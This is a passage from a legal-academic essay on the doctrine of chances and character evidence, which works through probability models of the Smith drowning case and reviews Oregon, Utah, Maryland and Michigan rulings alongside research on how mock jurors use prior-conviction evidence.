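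The two women's deaths would have the same effect if they had married strangers in other towns instead of Smith, because the deaths show only that murder in the bath is more common than the jury thought. A simple test of whether evidence is about the accused is therefore to ask whether the other incidents would prove as much if they had involved someone else.

However, uncertainty about the general rate is a poor substitute for propensity. It cannot raise the probability above 20 per cent, the highest rate the jury considered possible. It also requires proof that the other women were murdered, which the prosecution lacked. Bavli also raises a legal objection. He allows that, logically, events might have no more in common than "a generic probability distribution", but argues that courts do not accept this, since otherwise they could combine unrelated claims and award everyone the average of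 a small sample.

The first murder may instead have led to the others. Suppose that in July 1912 every husband has the same 1 in 2 million chance of drowning his wife, but a man who has done so and collected the money has a 1 in 2 chance of doing it again in each later marriage. After three drownings, the probability that Smith murdered Mundy is about 99.98 per cent, almost the same as in the calculation with a rare kind of husband.

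In this version, Smith acquires a tendency to repeat the crime by drowning Mundy. This matters under Rule 404(b) because he could not have drowned her in accordance with a disposition he did not yet have. So even in Smith's case, repetition need not mean that he acted in character when Mundy died.

This escape works only because the prosecutor charged the earliest death. If he had charged Lofty's murder, the jury would have been inferring that Smith acted on a disposition he had acquired by then. Prosecutors usually offer incidents that came before the charged event. The three drownings also don't show whether Smith became a wife-killer in 1912 or already was one. Both accounts predict almost the same series of deaths, so a juror would have no reason to prefer the one that complies with the rule.

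### Which shared causes count as character

So the inference to the charged event needs some connection, but the mathematics does not require that connection to be character. In the model of the rare husband, a hidden plan could replace the hidden type without changing any of the numbers. Whether the connection counts as character depends on what "character" means.

Character can be defined broadly, as any disposition towards a type of behaviour, or narrowly, as a general moral trait such as dishonesty, cruelty or violence. The two definitions classify some shared causes the same way and others differently.

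| Shared cause | Broad definition | Narrow definition |
|---|---|---|
| A violent temper | Character | Character |
| A tendency to drown wives for money | Character | Arguably not |
| A carer's habit of putting babies to sleep face down | Character | Not character |
| A plan for three particular fires | Not character | Not character |
| A grudge against one person | Not character | Not character |
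| An inherited illness or faulty wiring | Not character | Not character |

A plan is a decision to do certain things, and a person can make one without being disposed to do that sort of thing in general. A landlord who planned three fires to complete one fraud should have no reason to burn his fourth house, but one who burns houses whenever he needs money might burn that one too. A jury that hears only about the three fires cannot tell which kind of landlord he is. It needs other evidence, such as a letter to an accomplice or three insurance policies bought on the same day.

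Motive depends on what the accused wants and whom it concerns. Di Bello and colleagues use motive, such as a documented conflict with the victim, to show that evidence can be predictive yet specific to a particular crime. Such a conflict connects several attacks on that victim without suggesting that the accused attacks people generally. It connects attacks on different victims only if the attacks were all part of the same quarrel. Hatred of a whole group would connect attacks on its members, but it is a disposition on the broad definition, and many people would also call it a moral trait.

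Money is a different sort of motive, because many husbands stand to gain from a wife's death. The one in a million differs from the rest in being willing to kill for the money. The prospect of gain helps explain why a killer would choose these women, but the calculation depends on his willingness to kill for it, which is a disposition.

The definitions differ most over tendencies that appear only in particular situations. If the situation predicts conduct better than general character does, as the studies Imwinkelried cites suggest, a narrow tendency may be better evidence than a broad trait. A man who drowns wives after they have made wills in his favour may be mild and honest with everyone else, and his general mildness would be of little use in predicting whether he would drown another wife. On the narrow definition, a court could say it was relying on a pattern of conduct in one situation,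 not on his character.

If specific tendencies are not character, the ban on other-acts evidence does not cover the doctrine of chances, but it also excludes very little of what it is supposed to keep out. An ordinary burglar's tendency to break into houses is also specific, and he too may be honest with his friends, so a prosecutor could prove his earlier burglaries to show that he burgles. The broad definition of character fits the ban better, and under that definition the argument against Smith, as a jury would naturally understand it, relies on character.

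The broad definition also has an odd result, as the carer in the table shows. A habit of putting babies to sleep face down, which is dangerous, might explain several deaths in one home without any intent to kill. The habit is a disposition towards a type of behaviour, so the broad definition counts it as character, even though it suggests that the carer is not a murderer. Something can therefore count as character without reflecting badly on the person. Of the two dangers in propensity reasoning, the risk that jurors will punish the person is lower for a habit like this, but they may still overestimate how reliably she followed it.

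### How the three arguments fare

Imwinkelried is right that jurors need not begin with a low opinion of the accused. If they thought Mother Teresa a hundred times less likely than other people to be a killer, the last column of the first table would apply to her, and three deaths would still be enough.

But the jurors would have to leave open the possibility that she had a disposition to kill. Suppose they were certain that she had none, while accepting that anyone might kill once under extreme pressure. Her fingerprints on a weapon could still persuade them that she had used it, but two more deaths could not persuade them that she was a killer unless they suspected a plan, a grudge or some other connection. So her good reputation does not prove that the doctrine works without relying on character.

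His modest conclusion, that one or some of the deaths were murder, is also less useful than it looks. If nothing connects the deaths, it does not help the jury decide whether Mundy was murdered. If the connection is that Smith is a killer, the conclusion is far too weak, because each of the three deaths was then almost certainly murder. He is right that nothing singles out the charged death, but the jury does not need anything to single it out when the connection is strong.

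Sullivan is right to compare rival explanations, as every calculation here does, but wrong to propose leaving out prior odds. The ratio for two drownings is 25 million whether one husband in a million or one in 100 million is a killer, yet the probability that Smith is a killer is 96 per cent in the first case and 20 per cent in the second. Even a single drowning gives a ratio of 5,000 in favour of the hypothesis that he is a killer, far above the ratio of ten that Sullivan requires for proof beyond reasonable doubt, although the drowning was almost certainly an accident.

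Sullivan could answer that the jury should compare two accounts of Mundy's death, not two kinds of husband. She drowned on either account, so her drowning alone favours neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the two deaths in Clark's case the same way. The ratio must then come from the deaths of Burnham and Lofty. If Smith murdered Mundy, the chance that he drowned both his later wives is 1 in 4. If she died by accident, the chance that both of them drowned as well is about 1 in 100 million. The ratio is therefore 25 million. But the figure of 1 in 4 rests entirely on the assumption that a man who drowns one wife is likely to drown others. If the murders were spread evenly over all husbands, the ratio would be 1. Smith's propensity therefore enters the ratio as well as the prior odds, and a jury following Sullivan could ignore it only in the prior odds.

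The propensity can be moved back into the prior odds. Mackor and Prakken's *On Reporting Likelihood Ratio's of Exhaustive and Non-Exhaustive Hypotheses about Rare Events* suggests, from two case studies, that when all the possible causes of the evidence are rare, people may reason less fallaciously if that rarity goes into the prior odds. For Smith, this means comparing the 1 in 8 million chance that a husband is a killer and drowns three wives with the 1 in a trillion chance that an ordinary husband loses three by accident. The odds are again 125,000 to 1. How a court divides the calculation may affect how well jurors understand it, but it cannot determine whether the argument relies on propensity.

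Rothstein's premise that repeated incidents are evidence of guilt only if guilty people are more likely to have them holds in every version. His next premise is that guilty people are more likely to have them only because they tend to repeat the crime. This holds only in the loose sense that one person's crimes come in groups, since a plan, a quarrel with one victim or a first success can group crimes too. A critic who objects to using the doctrine in a particular case therefore has to show that none of these three is a realistic explanation. That is not hard to do for the deaths of three women who had little in common except Smith and the money he would get.

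## How courts in Oregon and Utah have tested the distinction

Judges seldom have figures like these, but they still have to decide what connects the incidents a prosecutor wants to prove. Oregon and Utah have nearly the same rule on other-acts evidence, and their highest courts both reconsidered the doctrine of chances between 2021 and 2023. Oregon's court kept the doctrine but sharply limited its use, while Utah's court abandoned it but continued to admit such evidence.

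### A shooting and a truck

The doctrine entered Oregon law in *State v. Johns* (1986), where a man was on trial for murdering his second wife. He had called the police right after the shooting and said that she had fired at him and that the gun had gone off when he tried to take it from her. The prosecutor responded with evidence that he had deliberately assaulted his first wife six years earlier. The prosecutor said that on both occasions the man's career and marriage were in trouble, he depended on his wife for money, and he had threatened her.

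The Oregon Supreme Court allowed the evidence. It quoted Wigmore on the hunters and adopted Imwinkelried's explanation of why the doctrine avoids character. But it apparently approved using the evidence to show that this man, when upset at home, "will act violently and intentionally", which describes his disposition. Nobody claimed that the earlier assault was an accident, so the case involved only one supposed accident and the jury had no series of accidents to find improbable.

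Later decisions narrowed *Johns* without correcting it. In *State v. Leistiko* (2012) and *State v. Tena* (2018), the court said prosecutors could use the doctrine only to show that an act was intentional, not that the accused had done it. This limited what prosecutors could prove with the doctrine, but they could still ask jurors to infer intent from character.

The court returned to the problem in *State v. Skillicorn*. David Skillicorn had driven his employer's truck to visit his girlfriend, who declined to leave with him. Moments later the truck hit the back of her car in the driveway. He went inside to apologise, then drove off and hit a neighbour's car. He told the police that the truck, which already had problems he was supposed to fix, had jumped forward when he put it in drive.

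The prosecutor tried to prove that Skillicorn had rammed his girlfriend's car on purpose by showing that he had sped away after an earlier quarrel and driven over the kerb onto a grassy bank. In her closing argument she reminded the jury of testimony that when he "gets angry, he acts out", and said he had done the same this time. Oregon's intermediate appeal court thought this looked like "a classic propensity theory" but upheld the conviction because it was bound by *Johns*. The Oregon Supreme Court reversed, and overruled *Johns* to the extent that it allowed such reasoning. The prosecutor had not argued that Skillicorn's vehicles had malfunctioned an extraordinary number of times, an argument the doctrine of chances might have supported.

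The court used an example about theft to explain the error, which it called a "false set". A man says he took something by accident, and the prosecutor proves that he stole things deliberately on two other occasions. The odds that all three takings were accidents are zero, but only because the jury already knows that two of them were thefts, so the jury learns nothing from that about the third.

This is logically right. Before considering the charged event, the jury already knows that the three takings were not all accidents. Even Imwinkelried's modest conclusion, that one or some of the incidents were not accidents, therefore adds nothing. The two thefts could still be relevant in other ways. The court suggested that they might be part of a plan, for instance if the man used what he stole in them to commit the charged theft.

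### Whether a known crime can count

The rule against false sets is awkward because the doctrine can stop supporting the admission of evidence just when that evidence becomes almost conclusive. In the invented figures for Smith, one husband in 100 million is a killer. If two of Smith's wives have drowned and there is no other evidence about how, the probability that he murdered Mundy is 20 per cent. If he then confesses to drowning the other wife, that probability rises to nearly 100 per cent. But the other death is no longer a supposed accident, so under *Skillicorn* it drops out of the set and the doctrine no longer supports admitting it.

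The rule separates cases in which the prosecutor can already prove the defendant's disposition from cases in which the jury has to infer it from the series. It does not separate evidence that relies on a disposition from evidence that does not, because both probabilities depend on Smith's disposition.

At the start of the trial, an unexplained drowning probably makes jurors less angry than a confessed murder would, which is one possible defense of the result. But that difference shrinks as jurors come to suspect that Smith was responsible for the drowning, and the drowning helps the prosecution only to the extent that they suspect him.

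Imwinkelried criticizes the rule on different grounds in his 2021 article. He thinks the court decided *Skillicorn* correctly, because driving onto grass is too unlike hitting a parked car and because the prosecutor openly argued from character. But he thinks the court came close to holding that an incident counts only if the accused claims it was an accident. He had used similar language himself, and now considers it "unsound".

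He argues that a judge applying the doctrine estimates how often an innocent person would experience such events and counts how often the accused experienced them. The estimate assumes an innocent state of mind, but the count doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. He compares this with how courts detect discrimination in jury selection. An expert calculates how many members of a minority would have served if the lawyers had acted in good faith, then counts how many did serve. Any conclusion about the lawyers' motives comes afterwards, from the gap between the two numbers.

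The comparison works as long as the motives are unknown. If a lawyer admitted rejecting half of the minority jurors because of their race, those rejections would still widen the gap, but they would be poor evidence of coincidence. They would help explain why he rejected the other half only by showing that he was prejudiced.

Imwinkelried argues more persuasively that a rule that depended on what the accused claimed would tend to hurt the innocent and help the guilty. An innocent man with several past accidents would say so, making all of them admissible against him. A guilty man could keep quiet. If it were too late to prosecute him for the earlier crimes, he might even do well to admit them to the judge before trial, since deliberate acts would not count.

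The court's reasoning does not quite require such a rule, though. The court objected to counting events that are "known" not to be accidents, and an accused person's silence does not make an event known to be deliberate. Ten months later, in *State v. Jackson*, it treated the doctrine as properly raised when the prosecutor merely expected the accused to blame chance. A believable confession might therefore still keep the evidence out in Oregon, although silence would not.

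Imwinkelried proposes a compromise in which the judge would count the earlier incident whether or not it was deliberate, but would normally use Rule 403 to stop the prosecutor from telling the jury that it was deliberate. In a poisoning case, jurors would hear that another of the man's wives had died of poison, but not that he had given it to her. This would spare the accused the most damaging detail, but the court would be asking jurors to consider whether the deaths were a coincidence when the judge knows they were not. On the figures for Smith, jurors would be working with a probability of 20 per cent when the court had evidence that put it near 100.

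### Four murders in Portland

The problem of known crimes did not arise in *Jackson*, because nobody had proved who committed any of the murders. According to the court's opinion, *State of Oregon v. Homer Lee Jackson III* (FindLaw, 2021), four young Black women who worked as prostitutes were murdered in Portland between 1983 and 1993. Investigators found DNA that was Homer Jackson's, or consistent with his, at all four scenes: on a belt near one woman's body, on a cigarette butt in the abandoned house where another lay, under the fingernails of a third, and in a bite mark on the fourth.

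The prosecutors wanted to use the evidence from all four scenes to prove each murder. They expected Jackson to say that he often paid for sex and had met the women for reasons unrelated to their deaths. A criminologist testified that the chance of a prostitute being murdered in any given 24 hours was 1 in 160,000. The prosecutors argued that one such coincidence might be believable, but that it "defies all common sense" that he was as unlucky three more times.

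That argument's strength depends heavily on how long traces of a visit last. An extreme case is a man who visits a different prostitute every day for ten years. If his DNA would be found only when a woman died within a day of seeing him, the chance of finding it at four or more murder scenes is about 1 in 90 million. If it stayed on her belongings for thirty days, and her risk over that time was thirty times as great, the chance is about 1 in 190. For one victim, the prosecutors' expert thought the amount of DNA under her fingernails suggested contact within about five hours of her death. The DNA on a cigarette butt almost certainly identified who smoked it, since the odds against it matching someone else were more than 10 billion to 1, but it didn't show when they did.

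The trial judge excluded the evidence because he thought the statistics invited "speculation and conjecture," and he ordered a separate trial for each murder. The Supreme Court upheld the exclusion on a different ground. It assumed that the prosecutors had proved the coincidence was as improbable as they said, and accepted that jurors could reach that conclusion without thinking about Jackson's character. It then asked what that conclusion had to do with any one of the murders.

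The court answered that the doctrine supports only an intermediate inference about the whole set of scenes. Jurors may infer that chance does not explain Jackson's DNA being at all four. But if chance might reasonably explain it at one scene, adding more scenes "never changes the underlying odds" for that one. The prosecutors needed a further step to get from the set to the charged murder, and the court would not let them use the doctrine as that step.

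The court's point is right for unconnected events, as the calculations about Mundy showed, but it is too broad, because other scenes can change the odds enormously if something connects them. The ruling is still a sensible way to run a trial, since it requires the prosecutor to state the connection.

In a supplementary brief, the prosecutors argued that chance was unlikely to explain Jackson's DNA at all four scenes, so he was probably present at each murder, and so he was probably the killer each time. They maintained that every step was about probability. The court found that they had supported the inference that he was present at each murder only by asserting that it was "reasonable". In a trial for the fourth woman's murder, evidence from the other scenes would matter only if jurors believed that he had killed the other three women. If they thought chance explained his DNA at those scenes,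 it would not help them decide who killed the fourth.

The court then imagined that Jackson had confessed to three of the murders. The prosecutors accepted that they could not use those killings to prove that he killed a fourth woman, because that would be character reasoning. The court saw no reason why circumstantial evidence of the same three killings should be more admissible than a confession. This removes the oddity left by *Skillicorn*, because proven and unproven crimes now get the same treatment. Both are inadmissible if the jury can connect them to the charged crime only through the accused's character.

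Justice Garrett, joined by Justice Balmer, agreed with the result but thought the majority had been too abstract. He spelled out the steps he believed the prosecutors had left unstated: something other than coincidence must link the four scenes, the only candidate is Jackson's unusual tendency to be present when young Black prostitutes died violently, and that tendency makes it more likely that he was present at the charged murder. This is close to Rothstein's argument. Garrett quoted Rothstein on a related point, that the rule bans reasoning from character but not from every kind of propensity. He noted that courts have long let prosecutors identify an offender by a distinctive method, which is an inference from a tendency. He wanted the court to reconsider treating "character" and "propensity" as equivalent, but not in this case, because nobody had asked it to.

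Garrett's list leaves out the possibility that Jackson was a regular customer in the neighbourhood where all four women worked, and that somebody else killed them. That would connect the scenes and make his DNA at several of them less surprising. Jurors would have had to weigh this possibility if the evidence had been admitted.

Under the ruling, prosecutors at the trial for the fourth murder could show that DNA from the bite mark matched about one man in 3,896, but not that the defendant's DNA had been found beside three other bodies. Anyone who objects to this result is objecting to the ban on character evidence, which the court applied consistently. A judge who followed *Jackson* in Smith's case would have to ask what besides Smith's character connected Mundy's death to the others, and without evidence of a plan would probably exclude evidence of the other deaths.

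These rulings do not govern every Oregon trial. In 1997 the legislature added a separate provision that displaces the ban on propensity evidence in criminal cases, except where the constitution requires the ban. The Oregon Supreme Court has said that this provision lets judges admit propensity evidence in prosecutions for child sexual abuse after weighing it against the risk of unfair prejudice. The court has also suggested that due process might forbid such evidence for most other crimes. The prosecutors in *Skillicorn* chose not to rely on the provision, and the murders in *Jackson* took place before it existed.

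### Utah drops the doctrine

Utah's courts had mostly applied the doctrine to accusations. *State v. Verde* (2012), the decision Garland criticised, allowed prosecutors to call other accusers to rebut a claim that the complainant had made up the story. The Utah Supreme Court set four conditions: the point had to be genuinely in dispute (materiality), and the accusations had to be similar to one another, independent, and more frequent than an innocent person could expect. A judge who found all four then had to weigh the permitted inference against the forbidden one under Rule 403.

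*Richins* showed how hard this was to apply. A fifteen-year-old girl said she had seen a man masturbating in his yard, and the trial judge let the jury hear about four earlier occasions when people had accused him of exposing himself or masturbating in public. *State v. Richins* (2021) describes one account in which he had moved his car close to a woman's before she returned to it and saw him. The Utah Supreme Court threw out the conviction. The lower court had misunderstood the frequency requirement, and the trial judge had never weighed the permitted inference against the forbidden one. The risk that jurors would draw the forbidden inference was so great that no instruction could have cured it. According to Justia's summary, the court also said that the doctrine needed more careful explanation if it was to remain part of Utah law.

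Torrey Green, a former Utah State University football player, had joined a professional team when a newspaper reported in July 2016 that several women had accused a former student of sexual assault. Prosecutors charged him in cases involving seven women, and six of the cases were tried together. Green said that all six women were lying. He suggested that they wanted money or attention, were upset at not getting a second date, or needed an excuse for breaking a curfew. The trial judge applied *Verde* and let the jury use each woman's account in deciding the charges involving the others. The jury convicted him on eight counts, including the rape of five women, and acquitted him on four.

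On appeal, Green and the prosecutors both asked the Utah Supreme Court to overrule its decisions on the doctrine. Chief Justice Durrant (2023) agreed, writing for a unanimous court in *State v. Green*. He wrote that attempts to clarify the doctrine had produced "more confusion than light" and that its requirements had departed from the text of the rules. In future, judges would ask whether the evidence was relevant, whether it had a proper purpose other than showing character, and whether the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed its value.

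The court then applied this test to Green and upheld the admission of all six accounts. They served the proper purpose of rebutting his claim of fabrication. Durrant acknowledged that Rule 404(b) does not list this purpose, but the rule's list is only illustrative. Green had put the women's honesty in issue, and several similar accusations "corroborated each woman's story".

One woman's account corroborates another's only if a man who assaults one woman is more likely to assault another, as the example of a man and his two colleagues showed. Rebutting fabrication also means showing that the accusation is true, which for most of these charges means that Green committed the crime. So "rebutting fabrication", like "lack of accident", is only a name for the conclusion that the evidence is meant to support.

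The best reply relies on the details of the women's accounts. The trial judge noted that most of the women had met Green on a dating app, that most had gone to his apartment and watched a film, and that several remembered him telling them that they liked it or would like it. Six people inventing stories separately would be unlikely to agree on so much. But meeting online and watching a film would also appear in truthful accounts of dates that involved no crime, so those details show only that the women had met him in similar ways. His ignoring each refusal, and what he said as he did so, are much stronger evidence. If the women did not copy one another, the natural explanation is that Green behaved this way. Under a narrow definition of character, that may be only a pattern of conduct, but it is still a tendency.

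Some of the other evidence at the trial rebutted fabrication without relying on any tendency. All six women had told someone about an assault before the first newspaper article appeared. One told a boyfriend in late 2013 and wrote a poem about it at the time; another woke her roommate on the night it happened. A woman who described an assault in 2013 could not have got the idea from an article in 2016. These earlier statements are weaker evidence against the claim that someone lied at the time to explain a broken curfew, but they make it harder to believe that publicity produced the accusations. The argument from coincidence needs the accusations to be independent in this way.

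Green had complained that the doctrine lacked adequate safeguards, but when the court abandoned the doctrine, it also removed the safeguards that existed. Prosecutors no longer have to establish independence or unusual frequency before offering the evidence, though a judge can still consider similarity when weighing it under Rule 403, as happened in Green's case. Durrant also treated *Richins* as less relevant, because the comparison of permitted and forbidden inferences belonged to the discarded framework. Garland had argued that the doctrine was ready to be overturned, but defence lawyers in Utah may now be worse off without it.

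Oregon's judges would have asked how, step by step, one woman's account supported the truth of another's. In Utah, admissibility under Rule 404(b) now depends on the purpose the prosecutor gives, which is close to the looser reading of the federal rule. The outcome in *Green* may still be defensible. An English court could have admitted the same accounts openly as evidence of propensity, as one did with the accounts of the dentist's patients in *Chopra*. But an English judge would have told the jurors to be sure of the propensity before relying on it. The judge in *Green* told the jurors that the evidence was not admitted to show a criminal propensity or a character trait, and so warned them against the inference that gave it most of its force.

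### Maryland and Michigan

Courts elsewhere have not settled on either approach. Imwinkelried wrote in 2021 that most American jurisdictions accepted some version of the doctrine, and courts have reached different conclusions since then.

Maryland's highest court followed Oregon in *Francois Browne v. State of Maryland* in November 2023. Browne was on trial for beating his girlfriend's seventeen-month-old son to death. Five years earlier he had pleaded guilty to child abuse resulting in the death of his own baby, without admitting that he had done it. The prosecutor spent most of a day of the roughly three-day case on the earlier death, and argued that one man was unlikely to be innocently involved in two such deaths. The medical experts on both sides agreed that somebody had killed the boy deliberately, so the only question was who. The court ordered a new trial. It said the doctrine might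 be useful in other circumstances, but here it was "merely" a "cover" for reasoning that a man who had killed one child had killed another.

When the Maryland court referred to other circumstances, it seems to have had in mind cases like *Woods*, with its many unexplained episodes of cyanosis. But Maryland also requires clear and convincing proof that the accused was involved in the other bad acts. The trial judge in Browne's case had used that requirement to exclude a third incident, in which a baby whose mother Browne was dating suffered a broken leg and ribs and nobody was charged. The doctrine is most useful when it is uncertain whether each incident was a crime. If judges require clear proof of wrongdoing for each incident, they will exclude the uncertain ones and leave only proven crimes, which cannot support the argument from coincidence.

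Michigan's Court of Appeals went the other way in March 2026, when it upheld the use of the doctrine to admit evidence of two earlier controlled buys (drug purchases that the police arrange and watch), according to the State Bar of Michigan's *People v. Reyna* (2026). A person who sells drugs to an informant twice has not done so by accident. Oregon's court would therefore call those sales a false set and say they showed only that the seller was the kind of person who sold drugs, unless there was some doubt about whether he knew what he was handing over.

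## Can jurors weigh coincidence without judging character?

The judge in *Green* told the jurors not to treat the women's accounts as evidence of a criminal propensity. Imwinkelried's defence of the doctrine depends partly on warnings like this one. It therefore matters how much evidence of other acts changes verdicts, and whether it changes them less when the judge tells the jury to consider only whether so many incidents could be a coincidence.

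Psychologists have studied the first question for more than fifty years, but nobody appears to have published an experiment that directly tests the second. The closest research is on limiting instructions, which allow jurors to use evidence for one purpose but not another. Most of it concerns previous convictions. These are proven crimes, which the Oregon court would not count as supposed accidents, and a juror who hears about one conviction has no series of misfortunes to explain. The experiments are therefore only indirect evidence of what jurors would do with two unexplained drownings.

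### How much a criminal record changes verdicts

Wissler and Saks (1985), in *On the Inefficacy of Limiting Instructions*, gave 160 adults a short description of a trial for car theft or murder. Some read nothing about the defendant's record, while others read that he had a prior conviction for the same crime, for the other crime, or for perjury. When no record was mentioned, 35 per cent voted to convict in the car theft case and 50 per cent in the murder case. Any prior conviction raised these rates, and one for the same crime raised them most.

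American judges often admit a defendant's criminal record only as evidence of whether he is a truthful witness. But the record didn't change how credible these mock jurors found him, and a perjury conviction, which bears most on honesty, hurt him less than a previous conviction for the same crime he was charged with. The jurors seem to have used the record to judge what he had done.

The psychologist Sally Lloyd-Bostock found a more selective effect in England. A recent conviction for a similar crime made mock jurors more confident of guilt. After deliberating, jurors who heard of a recent conviction for a different crime were less confident of guilt than those told that the defendant had no record. The exception was a conviction for indecently assaulting a child, which counted against the defendant whatever the charge. *Prior Conviction Evidence* (Schmittat, 2022), a review of 28 experimental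 samples, suggests that jurors may expect offenders to keep to one type of crime. This is propensity reasoning, but not a general hostility to criminals, which would have made convictions for different crimes harmful too.

A meta-analysis that Schmittat cites combined 19 samples and found a small average correlation, 0.12, between hearing about a defendant's record and judging the defendant guilty. If half of all jurors heard about a record and half of all jurors convicted, a correlation of that size would mean that about 56 per cent of those who heard about a record convicted, compared with 44 per cent of those who did not.

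Pearson, Law and colleagues (2018) reached a similar result by a different method in *Modelling the effects of crime type and evidence on judgments about guilt*. They showed about 600 people online brief crime descriptions with randomly chosen evidence. A related conviction raised confidence in guilt by about 10 points out of 100, and an unrelated one by about 5. DNA or other physical evidence raised it by about 30. The accusation and the description of the crime alone added about 20 points, more than either type of conviction.

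These averages may understate the effect of a known prior conviction when jurors deliberate together. In a Canadian experiment with 160 people, 45 per cent of individuals convicted a man when they knew he had a burglary conviction, compared with 40 per cent when they knew of none. Among people who decided in groups, 40 per cent of the groups convicted him when they knew of the conviction, and none did when they didn't.

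Most of the experiments used a single conviction, so they also provide little evidence about how jurors respond to a long series of incidents. This gap matters for the doctrine of chances because a juror who reasons from coincidence should care a great deal about the number of incidents. One English pilot study compared one earlier conviction with two and found that the second added nothing, but it proves very little because it had only 54 students, most of whom answered "cannot decide".

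Theodore Eisenberg and Valerie Hans studied more than 300 real American trials. When defendants with records testified, juries learned about the record roughly half the time. *The Costs of Testifying in One's Own Defense* (Colb, 2009) reports that this knowledge could significantly raise the odds of conviction in marginal cases. According to Schmittat, the record made a difference only when the other evidence was weak. *Prior Convictions at Criminal Trials* (2009) reports that the record did not affect how credible jurors found the defendant, which Wissler and Saks also found in their experiment.

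Real trials have the advantage that their verdicts matter, but nobody assigns defendants to them at random. A defendant with a record can often keep it from the jury by not testifying, but jurors hold silence against him too. In *The Silence Penalty*, Bellin (2018) used a simulation with 400 mock jurors and data from real trials, and concluded that silence does about as much harm as a record. Comparing defendants whose records came out with defendants who stayed silent could therefore make a record look almost harmless.

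### Whether instructions change how jurors use the evidence

Schmittat finds limiting instructions "largely ineffective" at removing the effect of a previous conviction. In some experiments they increased guilty verdicts, perhaps by drawing attention to the conviction. Instructions to ignore evidence do not work reliably either. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants and found that inadmissible evidence reliably moved verdicts toward the side it favored.

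Jurors would find an instruction about coincidence harder to follow than most. The permitted and forbidden inferences are so similar, as Morris argued, that a juror might not notice which one she had drawn.

But jurors do pay some attention to the judge's instructions. Some defendants claim entrapment, meaning that the police induced them to commit the crime. Under one version of this defence, jurors may consider whether the defendant was already inclined to commit it. Under another, they must judge the conduct of the police instead. In an experiment with 147 students, a previous drug conviction affected verdicts most when the law allowed jurors to use it. An instruction on coincidence might also work better if it asked jurors how often an innocent person would have such accidents, rather than only telling them not to think about character.

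In *Convictions Based on Character*, the experiment closest to a test of the doctrine, Cicchini and White (2018) gave 249 people a summary of a trial in which a woman said that a man had touched her sexually after she fell asleep at a party. One group read that both sides agreed the defendant was the man standing over her and that no other man had come back into the room. The other group read instead about his conviction for touching another woman without her consent. They were instructed to use it only to decide who had committed the offence, and not to conclude that he was a bad person and therefore guilty. In the first group 33.1 per cent convicted, compared with 48.0 per cent in the second.

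The permitted use of the conviction could at most prove the man's identity completely, and the agreed facts had already done that for the first group. The extra 15 percentage points therefore probably came from some other use of the conviction, though agreeing to the facts may also have made the first group's defendant look candid.

Cicchini and White conclude that cautionary instructions do not work. Their experiment does not quite show that, because no group read about the earlier conviction without the instruction. The instruction may still have reduced the conviction's effect. We also cannot tell from the verdicts whether jurors inferred that the defendant had probably done it again or simply wanted to punish him.

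Better instructions may be possible. Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, tested four measures together. Mock jurors heard a reason to suspect the motives of the side that had introduced the evidence and a substantive reason to ignore it. They also promised to disregard such evidence and advised future jurors on how to do so. Jurors who received all four measures convicted less often than those who heard only the standard instruction. But these jurors had to ignore the evidence, while jurors applying the doctrine of chances have to keep thinking about the other deaths. It would be odd for a judge to admit those deaths as powerful evidence and then give jurors reasons to distrust that evidence.

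The most realistic study comes from Australia, where the Royal Commission into Institutional Responses to Child Sexual Abuse wanted to know whether trying several complaints together is unfair to the accused. Researchers showed 90 mock juries a professionally acted trial and studied their deliberations, according to Charles Sturt University's *Jury reasoning*. They compared trials involving one complainant with a joint trial involving three. They found "negligible" support for the idea that joint trials produce verdicts based on prejudice against the defendant's character, according to the New Zealand Law Society's *Research tests jury reasoning in institutional child sexual abuse trials*.

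This is reassuring about the risk that jurors will convict a man for his bad character. It is less helpful on whether they can avoid reasoning from propensity, because the joint trials included tendency evidence, which jurors are allowed to use that way. A juror may also decide to require less proof without saying so during deliberations.

Withholding details about the other incidents can cause racial disparities in jurors' judgments. Macleod (2023), in *Evidence Law's Blind Spots*, ran experiments with 1,131 mock jurors who read about either a Black or a white defendant. Jurors who heard nothing about a record rated the Black and white defendants equally likely to be guilty. Those who learned that the defendant had a conviction, but not what it was for, rated the Black defendant more likely to be guilty. The difference disappeared when jurors learned that the earlier crime was violent, because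 this raised their estimates of guilt more for the white defendant.

Macleod's finding counts against Imwinkelried's compromise of telling jurors that another wife had died of poison but not that the defendant had given it to her. Jurors would have to guess how she was poisoned, and their guesses might depend on who the defendant was. The finding also gives some support to Bavli's expectation that stereotypes matter less when the evidence is specific. However, the specific evidence removed the difference between the Black and white defendants only by making the white defendant look worse.

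### Whether jurors make too much of a tendency

Even if jurors reason from propensity, they may give it about the right weight. The legal concern that they give it too much weight is based partly on psychological research showing that people behave differently in different situations. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. A child's honesty on one test poorly predicted honesty on another, with an average correlation of about 0.23.

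Several tests were a better guide than one, but how much better depends on what one wants to predict. If single tests correlate at 0.23, a child's average over nine tests would correlate at about 0.73 with the average over nine more, but only at about 0.41 with any single further test. A criminal jury's task is like predicting the single test, because it has to decide what someone did on one occasion.

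These figures describe a broad trait across quite different situations. They are a good reason to doubt that a man who cheats at cards also stole a car, but they are much less relevant to a man whose wives drown in similar circumstances, because the situation is nearly the same each time.

Evidence about reoffending is closer to what courts need. In *Empirical Fallacies of Evidence Law* (2013), Tamara Rice Lave and Aviva Orenstein criticised the American rules that admit evidence of a defendant's other sexual offences, arguing that Congress had wrongly pictured sex offenders as a small group who nearly always reoffend. Later figures from the US Bureau of Justice Statistics support them on reoffending. Among prisoners released in 2005 after serving time for rape or sexual assault, 7.7 per cent were arrested for another such offence within nine years. Arrests miss unreported crimes, but even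 if the true figure were several times higher, most of these prisoners would not have committed another sexual offence.

But for other released prisoners, the figure was 2.3 per cent. So an earlier conviction can be quite informative even when the rate of reoffending is low. Suppose one of two released prisoners must have committed a rape, and only one of them had served time for a sexual offence. If arrests are a fair guide, the odds are about 3 to 1 that the one who had served time for a sexual offence did it. Lave and Orenstein's argument is strong against the claim that such men almost always reoffend, but a court only needs to know whether they offend more often than the people it is comparing them with.

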